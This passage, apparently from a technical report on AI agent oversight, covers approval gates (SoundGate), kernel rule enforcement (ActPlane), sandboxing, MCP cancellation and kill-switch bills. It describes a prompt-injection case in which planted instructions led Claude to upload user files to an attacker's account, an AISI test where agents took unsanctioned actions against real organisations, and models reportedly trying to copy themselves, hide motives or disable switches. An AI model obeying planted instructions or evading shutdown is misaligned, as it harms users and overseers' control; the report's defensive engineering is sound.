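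He chose those tasks because they need two actions, so the 500 runs don't show how common such tasks are. The reference solutions of τ-bench give some idea, since 45 of its 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. Issuing a refund and sending an email would be routine work for a support agent. How often current models propose both actions at once is still unknown.

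### Public incidents and fixes

Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers to find out whether users run into these failures, and found 13 direct reports across LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern actions or steps that ran again on resume, and two concern runs that continued after cancellation. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or timed out.

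The other five concern LangGraph's failure to keep several pending approvals apart. None describes an action that took place while someone was deciding. Khan acknowledges this and suggests that operators may not notice such actions or may blame the tool. That is possible, but no accident caused by the approval leak has been documented yet, although tests have established that the leak exists. The corpus can't be used to estimate how often any of the failures occurs, because nobody knows how many runs went well and Khan alone decided which reports to count.

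The maintainers have acknowledged parts of the problem. One filed an issue reporting that a LangGraph step with two pending approvals runs again after only one is answered. The issue was still open in July 2026 as a possible enhancement. By then the project had merged a partial fix for single approvals and had closed three related bugs in January. Three proposed changes would repair the ordering fault that Khan reported. None of the six projects seems to have replied publicly to the preprint, so it is unclear which of these behaviours they consider bugs.

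A framework can fix part of this problem itself. Ortus Solutions describes an error in its BoxLang AI framework that affected a request to check the weather and email the result. The framework asked the user to approve the weather lookup but never presented the email for approval. Since version 3.4.0, it has held the whole batch of actions at one checkpoint.

Khan argues that a framework which starts several actions together has only three options. It can make the other actions wait until every approval in the batch has an answer, which is slower. It can let them run without waiting, as the tested frameworks do. Or it can check each action against the state of the run immediately before executing it. τ-bench's agent takes the first option to an extreme, keeping only the first tool call in each reply and discarding the rest. A support desk that handles one ticket at a time would lose little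 by taking this precaution against the premature email, but it would not stop a worker thread from finishing a refund after staff have pressed stop.

The preprint has a single author, who also proposes the fix, and no other team has repeated the full set of tests. He tested most frameworks in only one release, so later versions may behave differently. The test programs are small and don't need access to a model, so a team can run them on the version it uses before relying on the stop control.

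## A gate that every side effect must pass

The three options for a framework that starts several actions together come from a short proof in *Stop Means Stop*. The proof makes two assumptions:

- Actions in the same step can run at the same time, and each can reach its commit point without waiting for the others.
- A request for approval pauses only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step returns control to the code that called it.

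Suppose one step contains an email and a refund that needs approval. The decision on the refund can't arrive until the step ends, so the email can reach its commit point first. If nothing delays the email, it leaks. If the framework's own schedule delays it, the framework has serialised the two actions. Otherwise, the email must wait for a component outside that schedule to release it. A gate is one such component, which Khan calls an admission point.

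The proof classifies the possible designs but doesn't establish which one to use. Khan acknowledges that it also doesn't show the gate must sit outside the framework, because a framework could build an admission point into its own tool-calling code. His reasons for using a separate program are practical. An operator can add one without waiting for the framework's maintainers, use it with several frameworks at once and keep it through upgrades.

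### SoundGate's algorithm

Khan's SoundGate is a small program that runs alongside the host. Before the host performs a side effect, it sends the gate the run's identifier (`run`), an idempotency key for the action (`key`), and a true-or-false value for whether the action needs approval (`needs_approval`). The host's code must set all three, because a model that could set `needs_approval` could exempt its own refunds from approval.

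The gate keeps a set of cancelled runs and three sets of actions: released, rejected and pending. It identifies each action by its run and key together. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is in cancelled:           refuse (cancelled)
    if (run, key) is in released:     refuse (duplicate)
    if (run, key) is in rejected:     refuse (rejected)
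    if needs_approval:                add (run, key) to pending; hold
    otherwise:                        add (run, key) to released; release

decide(run, key, approved):
    if run is in cancelled:           refuse (cancelled)
    if (run, key) is not in pending:  refuse
    remove (run, key) from pending
    if approved:                      add (run, key) to released; release
    otherwise:                        add (run, key) to rejected; refuse

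cancel(run):
    add run to cancelled
    drop its pending actions
```

The host performs the action only if the reply is "release". The gate checks for cancellation first, so it blocks any action submitted after a stop, even one that needs no approval.

The `submit` part follows the published listing, which has a fault. If the host resubmits a held refund with `needs_approval` set to false, the gate releases it. Khan reports that randomised tests found this fault in his code and that he fixed it there, but the listing doesn't include the fix. Anyone who builds a gate from the listing should add a check that keeps pending actions on hold.

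### The late-parcel ticket at the gate

Suppose the shop relies on its staff to spot the attacker's account number, with no provenance rule to refuse it first. The keys are shortened here to show whose account would receive the money:

| Time | Event | Gate's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The host submits `refund-attacker`, which needs approval | Hold |
| 10:04:30 | Staff reject it | Refuse |
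| 10:04:40 | The model proposes the same refund, and the host submits it again | Refuse (rejected) |
| 10:05:00 | The host submits `refund-customer`, which needs approval | Hold |
| 10:06:00 | Staff approve it, and the host pays | Release |
| 10:06:30 | The payment service is slow to answer, so the host retries | Refuse (duplicate) |
| 10:07:00 | Staff press stop | Run cancelled |
| 10:07:01 | A leftover worker thread submits `email-customer` | Refuse (cancelled) |

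The release at 10:06:00 is the reply to the staff member's decision, so the host has to pay the refund when that reply arrives. If the host resubmitted the refund before paying it, the gate would refuse it as a duplicate and the customer would not receive it.

The refusal at 10:06:30 prevents a second payment, but it can mislead the model about the first. In Khan's integrations, a refusal returns to the agent as an ordinary result meaning that the action did not happen. That is true of the retry, but the agent could conclude that the refund itself failed and tell the customer so when the money is already on its way. The host should return the outcome of the first attempt, or report that it is still unknown.

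A crash between the release and the payment causes the opposite problem. The gate has recorded the release, so it rejects every retry, even though no payment was made. If the host sends the payment service the same key, then before authorising another payment, staff can check with the service whether the first one went through.

SoundGate also doesn't automatically stop the premature email from the previous section. If the model proposes a refund and an email together and only the refund needs approval, the gate holds the refund and releases the email, because the algorithm doesn't record that a run is paused. Khan presents this as an advantage, since the agent's other work can continue while one action is held. In his tests, the gate held the parallel action because the host had submitted it as needing approval too. The shop could have the host require approval for any email that mentions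 a refund, or for every email while a refund from the same run is pending.

### Choosing the key

The key determines which actions the gate treats as the same. Khan describes three ways to choose it.

In his own integrations, the developer names the action and uses that name as the key, for example `refund:O-7716`. The key stays the same when a framework reruns a step or the model proposes the refund again with a different reason. But it is too broad for the late-parcel ticket, because once staff rejected the attacker's refund, the gate would also block the customer's refund for the rest of the run. It would also block a second legitimate refund on an order with two damaged items.

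Alternatively, the host can use a hash of the call's arguments as the key. A rerun step normally produces the same arguments and therefore the same key. But a model that writes an email a second time will probably change a few words, and the gate will then release the second version as a new email.

The third choice is the identifier that many frameworks give each tool call. Using it takes no extra work, but some frameworks may create a new one when they rerun a step, so developers need to check for this before relying on it.

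Khan argues that mistakes with keys are fail-safe because the gate never releases the same identity twice. This is convincing for keys that are too broad, since they cause a refusal that somebody can notice. A key that changes on every attempt is worse because it disables the protection against duplicates, so the shop can pay twice under two identities. For refunds, a sensible key would combine the order, the item and the account, and leave out anything the model words freely.

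Even with a good key, SoundGate detects duplicates only within one run. If the customer opens a second ticket about the same parcel, the new run can submit the same refund and SoundGate will treat it as new. The payment service can catch the duplicate if the key it receives does not include the run ID.

SoundGate doesn't receive the amount or the account unless the key contains them, so an approval covers whatever the host does under that key. The host can limit an approval to a €40 refund to one account by putting a hash of the arguments in the key or by checking an argument digest just before the call, as Das proposes.

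### A release just before a stop

Cancellation leaves a narrow gap, which the shop could hit as follows:

```
10:06:00.000  The gate releases the refund to a worker thread
10:06:00.001  Staff press stop, and the gate records the run as cancelled
10:06:00.002  The host reports the run as stopped
10:06:00.003  The worker thread sends the refund to the payment service
10:06:01.200  The payment goes through
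```

The gate has followed its rules, because the thread submitted the refund before the cancellation. But the refund reaches its commit point more than a second after the host reported the stop, which violates Khan's own definition of what an operator expects (clause B4).

Khan comes closest to this case in his list of things the gate does not promise, where he says it can't roll back an action already released and in flight at an outside service. But in the example above, the refund hadn't left the host when staff pressed stop. Khan also writes that a leftover thread's action cannot land once the caller has seen the stop, which is true only if the thread submits the action after the cancellation. His cancellation tests used these late submissions, so they don't cover actions submitted before it.

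The gap is usually short. A round trip to the gate took about 53 microseconds in one of Khan's benchmarks. But a busy machine can delay the thread for longer, and the payment service adds its own delay. Checking for cancellation again just before sending would narrow the gap but not close it.

A better solution is for the host to keep a list of released actions with unconfirmed outcomes, and show "stopping, one refund in progress" until the list is empty. Staff would then know that money might still move. The host would also need a way to handle a payment service that never responds, such as asking staff to check the payment by hand.

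### Keeping every action on the path through the gate

The gate can check only the actions that reach it. The simplest way to send them there is to wrap each tool in code that submits the action to the gate and performs it only after the gate releases it. Khan's wrapper has 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript. It is harder to find every tool with side effects in an existing product and keep the list complete.

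Suppose a developer at the shop adds a `send_voucher` tool and forgets the wrapper. These are the options Khan describes and what each does about the mistake:

| Method | What it leaves open | What happens to the unwrapped voucher tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Any tool that a developer forgets | It sends vouchers without a check, and nothing looks wrong |
| Linter, a program that searches the code for direct calls to listed functions | Calls that the program chooses while running, and calls inside other companies' libraries | The developer may get a warning before release |
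| Network limits set by the operating system | Files, local sockets and shared memory | Its first connection fails with an error |
| Network limits plus limits on files and system calls | Flaws in the operating system, and faults in the gate itself | It fails with an error on those routes too |

With wrappers alone, the mistake fails open, meaning the action goes ahead unchecked, and the tool could hand out vouchers for months before anyone notices. It is better for the mistake to fail closed, as it does with operating-system limits. The tool then doesn't work the first time someone tries it, so the developer finds the mistake in testing or a customer complains about a missing voucher.

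Khan built the network limits in two ways, both for Linux. One puts the tools and the gate in a closed network with no route to the outside. The other uses eBPF, a facility for running small checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to block every connection except those to the gate. He recommends the eBPF version where the system supports it, because it doesn't require a separate network. All five Python frameworks passed their tests inside the closed network, and the kernel blocked the connections that would have bypassed the gate.

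He used a filter on system calls to block the other routes. Without the filter, an unwrapped test tool could get data out through a file, a local socket and shared memory, but all three attempts failed once the filter was on. If a tool legitimately writes files, Landlock, another Linux feature, can limit it to one permitted folder.

A tool that can connect only to the gate can't reach the payment service, even after the gate releases its call, and SoundGate returns only a verdict. Khan ran the framework tests in the closed network without any outside services, so they show that unapproved connections fail but not how an approved refund would reach the payment service. A real shop would need a forwarder beside the gate to make the released calls. If the forwarder also held the payment service's credentials, a tool that found another way onto the network still couldn't pay anyone.

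### ActPlane

A wrapper can inspect a tool call but not what the call does once it runs. If the shop lets its agent run scripts, the host might receive a harmless-looking request to run `report.py`, a file that the agent wrote earlier and that contacts the payment service directly.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcing rules in the Linux kernel, where a program can observe every process that the agent starts. The kernel attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and passes them on when one process starts another or reads a file, so a rule can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can block a process that has read a password file from opening an outside connection, or block an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since its last edit.

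A rule has one of three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process after the operation, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. Only `block` can serve as a gate for an irreversible action. None of the three can hold an action, such as a refund, while a person decides whether to allow it.

The operator's rules load before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself, but it can't weaken the operator's. Letting the agent add rules is useful because many instructions depend on local knowledge. The kernel can't apply "run the tests" until something identifies the test command, and the agent can usually do that because it has already read the project.

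Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded tasks, some of which hid the forbidden action in a script. A decision counted as correct if permitted work continued without interference or if an agent that broke a rule then corrected itself. ActPlane was correct in 75.8% of cases. Three systems that check prompts or tool calls, including FIDES, scored between 45% and 49% and found almost none of the best-hidden violations.

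This is good evidence that checks on tool calls miss what happens inside scripts, but ActPlane also made many mistakes. It failed to detect 23% of the violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted tasks. Most of these errors came from the rules, which a language model had translated from plain English. After the model revised the rules once, using the violations they had missed, detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. The higher figure comes partly from the same cases that prompted the revision, so it is weak evidence of how well the revised rules would detect new violations.

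Much of ActPlane's score comes from the explanation it sends to the agent. A version that returned only a generic error detected about as many violations but scored 53.7%, because the agents rarely worked out how to comply. This difference matters less to an operator who only wants to prevent an action.

On a separate benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely on 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the failures were changes inside a remote service, such as a database update, which the kernel couldn't recognise. The shop's refunds also happen inside a remote service. ActPlane could stop a script from contacting the payment service, but it couldn't distinguish a €40 refund from a €4,000 one, so the shop would still need a gate for permitted refunds.

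The overhead was 1.9% on recorded agent work and up to 8.4% when the machine was compiling the Linux kernel with 100 rules loaded.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

Commercial hosts already use operating-system limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the limits in three products and several ways they failed. Willison (2026), who often complains that sandbox products are too poorly documented to judge, called it a fantastic overview.

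The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where the code can't reach the user's files. Claude Code, a programming agent, works on the user's own machine. It originally asked for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic concluded that people pay less attention as requests accumulate, although many of the approved actions were probably harmless. It added a sandbox that lets the agent write only in its working folder and blocks network access by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. Cowork, a product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users often can't judge whether a command is safe.

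In one attack on Cowork, data got out even though the limits worked as designed. The virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's servers. An attacker planted a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

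Anthropic now treats approving an address as granting access to everything the service there can do. If the shop's network rules allow connections to the payment service, the agent can use every function that the available credentials permit, including `change_payout_account`. The rules should therefore route requests through a component that identifies each operation before releasing it. Anthropic's fix is similar in that a proxy in the virtual machine now inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and accepts only those that carry that machine's own session token.

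Limits must also be in place before the agent can load anything untrusted. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker could put a command in those settings and have it run immediately. In Cowork, Anthropic later moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because some needed access to programs on the user's computer, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. If the shop used such a server for payments, a sandbox around the agent's code would not stop a bad refund.

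The three approaches complement each other:

| | SoundGate | ActPlane | Anthropic's sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Side effects that the host submits | Operations by every process the agent starts | Files and addresses that the agent's code can reach |
| Can it hold an action for a person? | Yes | No | Claude Code can ask the user |
| What gets past it | Actions that nobody submits | Changes inside a permitted remote service | Misuse of a permitted address |

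Anthropic also reports that standard components such as virtual machines held up, while the proxy it wrote itself failed. That is a reason for caution about SoundGate, which is new software by a single developer. Khan has used formal methods to check its core logic, but not the wrappers, network limits or forwarder that a shop would add.

### What the gate costs

To see whether the gate interferes with ordinary work, Khan ran the same 20 τ-bench shop tasks with and without it. The gate approved every change immediately, so it should never have stopped anything, and it released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in tasks that took more than half a minute. On 8 of the 20 tasks, the agent succeeded in only one of the two runs. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible since three of the eight favoured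 the gate, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

A separate test measured the gate in its durable mode, which writes each release to disk before replying so that a crash can't erase the record and allow a duplicate. With 128 clients at once, the gate handled about 12,000 submissions a second by saving many releases in a single write. With one client, it handled only 124 a second, and each took about 10 milliseconds. A small shop is closer to the one-client case, and 124 side effects a second is still far more than its support agent will need.

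Downtime is likely to be a bigger problem than delay. If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper has to refuse every side effect, because otherwise an outage would be a way around the gate. Khan built a version designed to run on three machines. When he killed the lead process, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an action that the first had already released. He ran all three processes on one computer, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a real network failure.

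### What the gate does not promise

SoundGate will hold a refund indefinitely if nobody approves or rejects it. The shop can add a timer that rejects it after an hour. Khan tested such a timer with a half-second limit, and a late approval had no effect, as intended. The customer still has no refund after the timer rejects it, so the host should also alert someone.

The gate can't ensure that staff decide well either. Staff who approve nearly everything will approve the attacker's refund, and the gate will release it. The agent also keeps reading and planning while it waits, and the facts may change before staff answer. If the parcel arrives during the hold, the gate will still release an approved refund unless the host checks the order again.

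The gate also does not undo completed actions. This matters most for actions with several stages, such as a card payment that a service first authorises and later collects. The gate can check each stage separately, but if staff approve the authorisation and reject the collection, the authorisation stays in place until someone cancels it with the payment service.

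## How far a stop must reach and who may order it

After staff press stop, the gate refuses every request from the cancelled run. This stops all of the run's work only if everything the run started still goes through the gate under the same identifier. A sub-agent that the host registered as a new run can continue after the original loop ends, and so can a script with its own copy of the payment password.

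### What can outlive the loop

Suppose the shop's agent can also run scripts, start sub-agents and schedule work. Any of these can still be active when its loop ends:

| What survives | Why | How the host cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Child processes, such as a script that exports orders | On Linux, ending a program does not end the programs it has started | Run each agent in its own container and kill the whole container |
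| Sub-agents | They have their own loops, perhaps on other machines | Give them the parent's run identifier, so that one cancellation covers them all |
| Jobs on remote servers, such as a bulk mailing | The server has accepted the job and no longer needs the host | Keep the server's job number, ask it to cancel and check that it has |
| Scheduled tasks | A separate scheduler starts them later | Store the run identifier with each task, and have the scheduler check it before starting |
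| Live credentials | They work for any program that holds them | Issue them for one run, with a short lifetime, and revoke them at the stop |

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that operators can't always see which sub-agents an agent has started. It recommends a registry of agents that operators regularly compare with the agents actually running. Services should deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This is better than searching for unregistered sub-agents during an emergency, because those sub-agents already have no access to the services.

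Revoking a credential may not work at once, because some access tokens contain everything a service needs to check them, and the service may accept a revoked token until it expires. The guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and an expiry time on any authority that one agent delegates to another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also warns in its *Agentic AI addendum* that access can linger when nobody properly decommissions an agent.

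The host should close the gate first, since that takes effect fastest, then revoke the run's credentials and kill its processes. It needs separate credentials of its own so that it can still check with the payment service whether the last refund went through.

### What MCP requires of a server

A host can ask a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server to cancel a request, but the protocol doesn't require the server to stop the work. Under *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's July specification, a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop processing, free the resources and send no response. It may ignore the notice if the work has finished, if it doesn't recognise the request, or if the request "cannot be cancelled". The page doesn't define which requests cannot be cancelled, so in practice the server's developer decides.

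How a client signals a cancellation depends on the connection. If the server communicates through standard input and output, the client sends a notice with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream instead, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. This rule is firmer, but it defines only what counts as a cancellation, and the server can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a dropped connection.

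The host may never receive the outcome of a cancelled request, because the server should not respond to it and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. According to *Cancellation*, the MCP Ruby SDK, a library for building servers, never forcibly ends a tool's code, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation itself. If `issue_refund` doesn't check, the refund goes through and the library suppresses the response that would have confirmed it. The host should therefore add every cancelled call to its list of actions with unconfirmed outcomes.

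### Cutting, winding down and pausing

Designers of industrial machinery have long had to decide how abruptly a machine should stop. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which have close counterparts for agents:

| Category | What happens to a machine | What a host would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, immediate cut | It loses power to its moving parts at once | Refuse every call, revoke credentials and kill processes |
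| 1, controlled stop | It uses power to come to rest, then loses it | Allow a short list of clean-up calls, then do the same |
| 2, controlled stop with power left on | It comes to rest and keeps its power | Start no new calls, but keep the context, processes and credentials |

Under the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop, a machine still has power, so a fault could set it moving again. A paused agent has the same weakness, because its credentials still work and a sub-agent that missed the pause can use them. A pause is suitable when a run is waiting for staff to answer a question or change its policy, but it isn't enough when an attacker may control the run.

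A controlled stop can be safer than an immediate one. A heavy saw blade, for example, can spin longer when its power is cut than when its motor brakes it. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, makes a controlled stop by default. It signals the main process to exit, waits ten seconds, and kills the process if it is still running. If an agent makes clean-up calls before it stops, those calls need the same kind of deadline.

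If the shop doesn't know why an agent is misbehaving, I would choose the immediate cut for anything that moves money. It can leave a ticket half-finished, but staff can usually deal with that more easily than with a second fraudulent payment.

### Half-finished work

Suppose the shop also lets its agent send replacement parcels. Each step can be reversed to a different degree:

| Step | What the shop can do afterwards | What it can't take back |
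|---|---|---|
| Reserve a replacement item | Release it | Another customer may have seen "sold out" and left |
| Book a courier | Cancel before collection | The courier may charge a fee |
| Refund the delivery charge | Ask for the money back | The customer may refuse |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

An action that makes up for an earlier one is called compensation. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic version for databases, called "sagas". They split a long transaction into steps and paired each step with a compensating one. If the transaction fails partway, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The order matters here too, because if the shop released the replacement item before it cancelled the courier, it could sell an item that the courier was about to collect.

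An agent cannot undo some of its actions. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. Before giving an agent a tool, an operator should identify which of the tool's actions the agent could not undo and require approval for them. The six agencies similarly recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

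The host or a member of staff should carry out the compensation, not the agent that caused the problem. The gate refuses everything from the cancelled run anyway, so compensation needs its own run, with new idempotency keys and the usual approvals. If compensation fails, for example because the courier has already left, a person has to take over.

Now suppose that staff stop the run while the delivery refund is in progress, because the courier's destination came from the ticket instead of the order. The host could save this record:

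```json
{
  "run": "run-73",
  "stop": "immediate",
  "ordered_by": "staff-12",
  "stopped_at": "2026-10-12T10:07:00Z",
  "reason": "courier destination came from the ticket",
  "actions": [
    { "key": "reserve:O-7802", "outcome": "done", "reversal": "release_stock" },
    { "key": "courier:O-7802", "outcome": "done", "reversal": "cancel_booking" },
    { "key": "fee-refund:O-7802", "outcome": "unknown", "reversal": null }
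  ],
  "credentials_revoked": ["payments-73", "courier-73"],
  "schedules_removed": ["follow-up-73"]
}
```

Without this record, a restarted agent would have to guess which steps it had completed. It might book a second courier, or assume the refund had gone through when it had not. The host has to write each entry before the action starts and update it afterwards, because if it waited until the stop to assemble the record, a crash would leave none. Anyone restarting the work should first resolve every "unknown".

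A safe restart requires cleaning the model's context as well as restoring the shop's data, because the context still contains the planted address and the agent may follow it again. The host can use the provenance envelopes to find the ticket message and remove it, along with every summary that lists it as a parent. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends restoring the "last known safe state". For an agent, that state has to include its context and saved memories.

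### What a slow stop costs

The damage during a stop depends on how many agents are running, how often they act and how long the order takes to reach them. Take 1,200 agents, about as many as were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, and suppose that each acts every 20 seconds. If the stop takes five minutes to spread and every agent continues until the end:

```
further actions = agents × delay / time between actions
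                = 1,200 × 300 s / 20 s
                = 18,000
```

If the agents stop one after another at an even rate, the total is about half that. A delay this long can easily happen by accident, for example if each host checks for stop orders only once every five minutes.

A shared gate that checks for cancellation before every action prevents most of the 18,000. Only actions the gate has already released can still take effect. If each action takes two seconds, about 120 are in progress at any moment. The gate would have to handle 60 requests a second, about half the rate SoundGate reached with a single client.

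AISI reports that its security team contained the hacking test incident, in which agents took action against real people and organisations, within roughly an hour of discovering it. The team had noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI halted related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most advanced models under review.

That hour doesn't include the time before anyone noticed. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to July 25–28, so the agents may have been active for about three days. Their 19 unsanctioned actions were unsuccessful and did no known harm, but the invented agents above could have taken 216,000 actions in an hour. Faster detection would have saved AISI far more time than a faster switch, and AISI is now adding real-time monitoring that can flag or stop such actions. After containment,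 AISI still had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify affected users.

### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

Many people should be able to stop an agent, but few should be able to restart it. A needless stop delays some of the shop's replies, while a premature restart can send money to an attacker.

Any staff member on duty should be able to stop a run without asking a manager, and so should the automated checks for the most serious signals. The host should still accept stop orders only from an authenticated channel. An agent should also be able to stop itself. The six agencies recommend that, by default, an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person.

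The shop can borrow another rule from machinery for restarts: resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine, only allow a separate start command. A named manager could do the reset after confirming that someone has found the cause, resolved the unknown outcomes and issued new credentials. Staff could then start the agent in the usual way. Without the separate reset, someone with a long queue of tickets will be tempted to restart the agent before these checks are done.

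The agencies advise operators to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and to decide when human approval is needed rather than leaving that decision to the agent.

### When the stop order cannot get through

A stop order may not reach the agents if the network or the control service is down. To guard against this, the operator can give each agent's gate a lease, which is permission to act that expires after a short time unless the control service renews it. If the gate loses contact with the service, the lease runs out and the gate blocks further actions. With a 30-second lease, the 1,200 agents could perform at most about 1,800 actions after losing contact, plus any already in progress.

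However, an outage of the control service stops every agent, including those working properly. A longer lease gives the service time to recover but also lets a runaway agent act for longer. The shop could require a lease only for refunds and emails, so the agent could still read tickets and prepare replies during a short outage.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent without using the host. For example, the payment company may let them disable the shop's key through its website. Staff should learn how to do this before they need to, and they must keep the login details where the agent can't reach them.

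### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and credit scoring. Once the obligation applies, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This seems closer to a controlled stop than to an immediate cut, although the article doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that answers questions about parcels would probably not count as high-risk.

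The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is advisory and covers a wider range of agents. It recommends that people be able to monitor and interrupt running tasks and reverse their effects. It also recommends limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and regular tests of incident plans. It doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and it is debatable whether issuing refunds qualifies.

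The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would apply to the companies behind the largest models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop would be exempt, but its model provider might not be.

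The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the department would verify its compliance. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The sponsor's copy of the bill allows companies to appeal but has no procedure for restarting a system after the danger has passed.

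These powers act on the provider's side. If the provider stopped the model, the shop's agent could not propose another refund, but a refund already in the host's queue would still go out. The shop would therefore need its own kill switch even if the bill became law.

The bill might also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But its definition of an incident excludes events during "structured testing", and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Breaking into another company's servers is arguably no longer part of a test, but the bill doesn't settle this.

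The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends on January 3. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists a kill switch among the proposals under discussion in early December, but reports no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

Another proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, is closer to what a host does. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would ask NIST, the US standards institute, to develop ways for organisations to find, monitor and control their agents. Its sponsors announced it in September.

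### Can it work, and what would it interrupt?

The main technical objection is that a capable model might resist being switched off. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models could copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites similar test results as an argument for the bill. The results show why a switch is needed, but requiring one by law doesn't make it work. The switch has to be somewhere the model can't access. Even then, a provider can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, whether the model copied itself there or someone downloaded it.

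TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the other objection, that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on the model. If the government shut down the model behind the shop's agent, customers would stop getting replies even though the shop had done nothing wrong. An appeal would not suspend the order. The company has 48 hours to file one and the department has five days to answer, so the first stage of an appeal alone could take a week.

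Supporters reply that a shutdown would be the last of several measures. The bill tells the department to consider slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. This is a reasonable answer, but the department only has to consider these options, and an earlier version may have the same flaw. Lieu adds that the bill would not dictate how companies build their models, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies with reliable controls will be able to deploy AI sooner and in more demanding settings. That may be true, but he offers no evidence.

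A business can act without waiting for the law. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider intervention capabilities in their contracts with AI vendors. The shop could ask its provider for notice of a shutdown where possible and for access to another model. It should also be able to send every ticket to a person, which it will need to do whenever its own staff press stop.

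## Testing labels, stops and scope checks with repeatable results

The shop needs to know that its stop button works before staff have to press it. One trial run is weak evidence. If the payment service answers quickly, the refund is complete before anyone presses stop, and a fault that lets late refunds through stays hidden. A developer who does see a late refund may be unable to reproduce it and so can't check a repair.

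A repeatable test gives the same result every time until someone changes the code. To write one, a developer has to find everything that can differ between two runs and replace it with something the test controls:

| What varies | How it could affect the shop's agent | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choices | It proposes the email before the refund in one run and after it in the next | A scripted model that returns fixed tool calls |
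| The clock | An approval expires in the middle of a test | A clock that moves only when the test moves it |
| Thread scheduling | A worker thread pays just before the stop or just after it | Pause points that force a chosen order |
| Network replies | The payment service is slow, or the order has changed since yesterday | Recorded replies |
| Generated identifiers and random values | The log never looks the same twice | A counter or a seeded generator |
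| Stored state | A counter still holds the total from an earlier test | A fresh copy of the host for each test |

The test's identifier generator should return a different but predictable value each time, such as `id-1`, then `id-2`. If it always returned the same value, a host that wrongly creates a new idempotency key for each retry would appear to work.

Setting a real model's temperature to zero may not make a test repeatable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. In Khan's comparison of shop tasks with and without his gate, the agent used GPT-4o at temperature zero, but 8 of the 20 tasks still ended differently. A second model played the customer and also varied, so this result doesn't establish that GPT-4o itself was inconsistent. A scripted model avoids this uncertainty and costs nothing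 to run.

### False findings without a controlled clock

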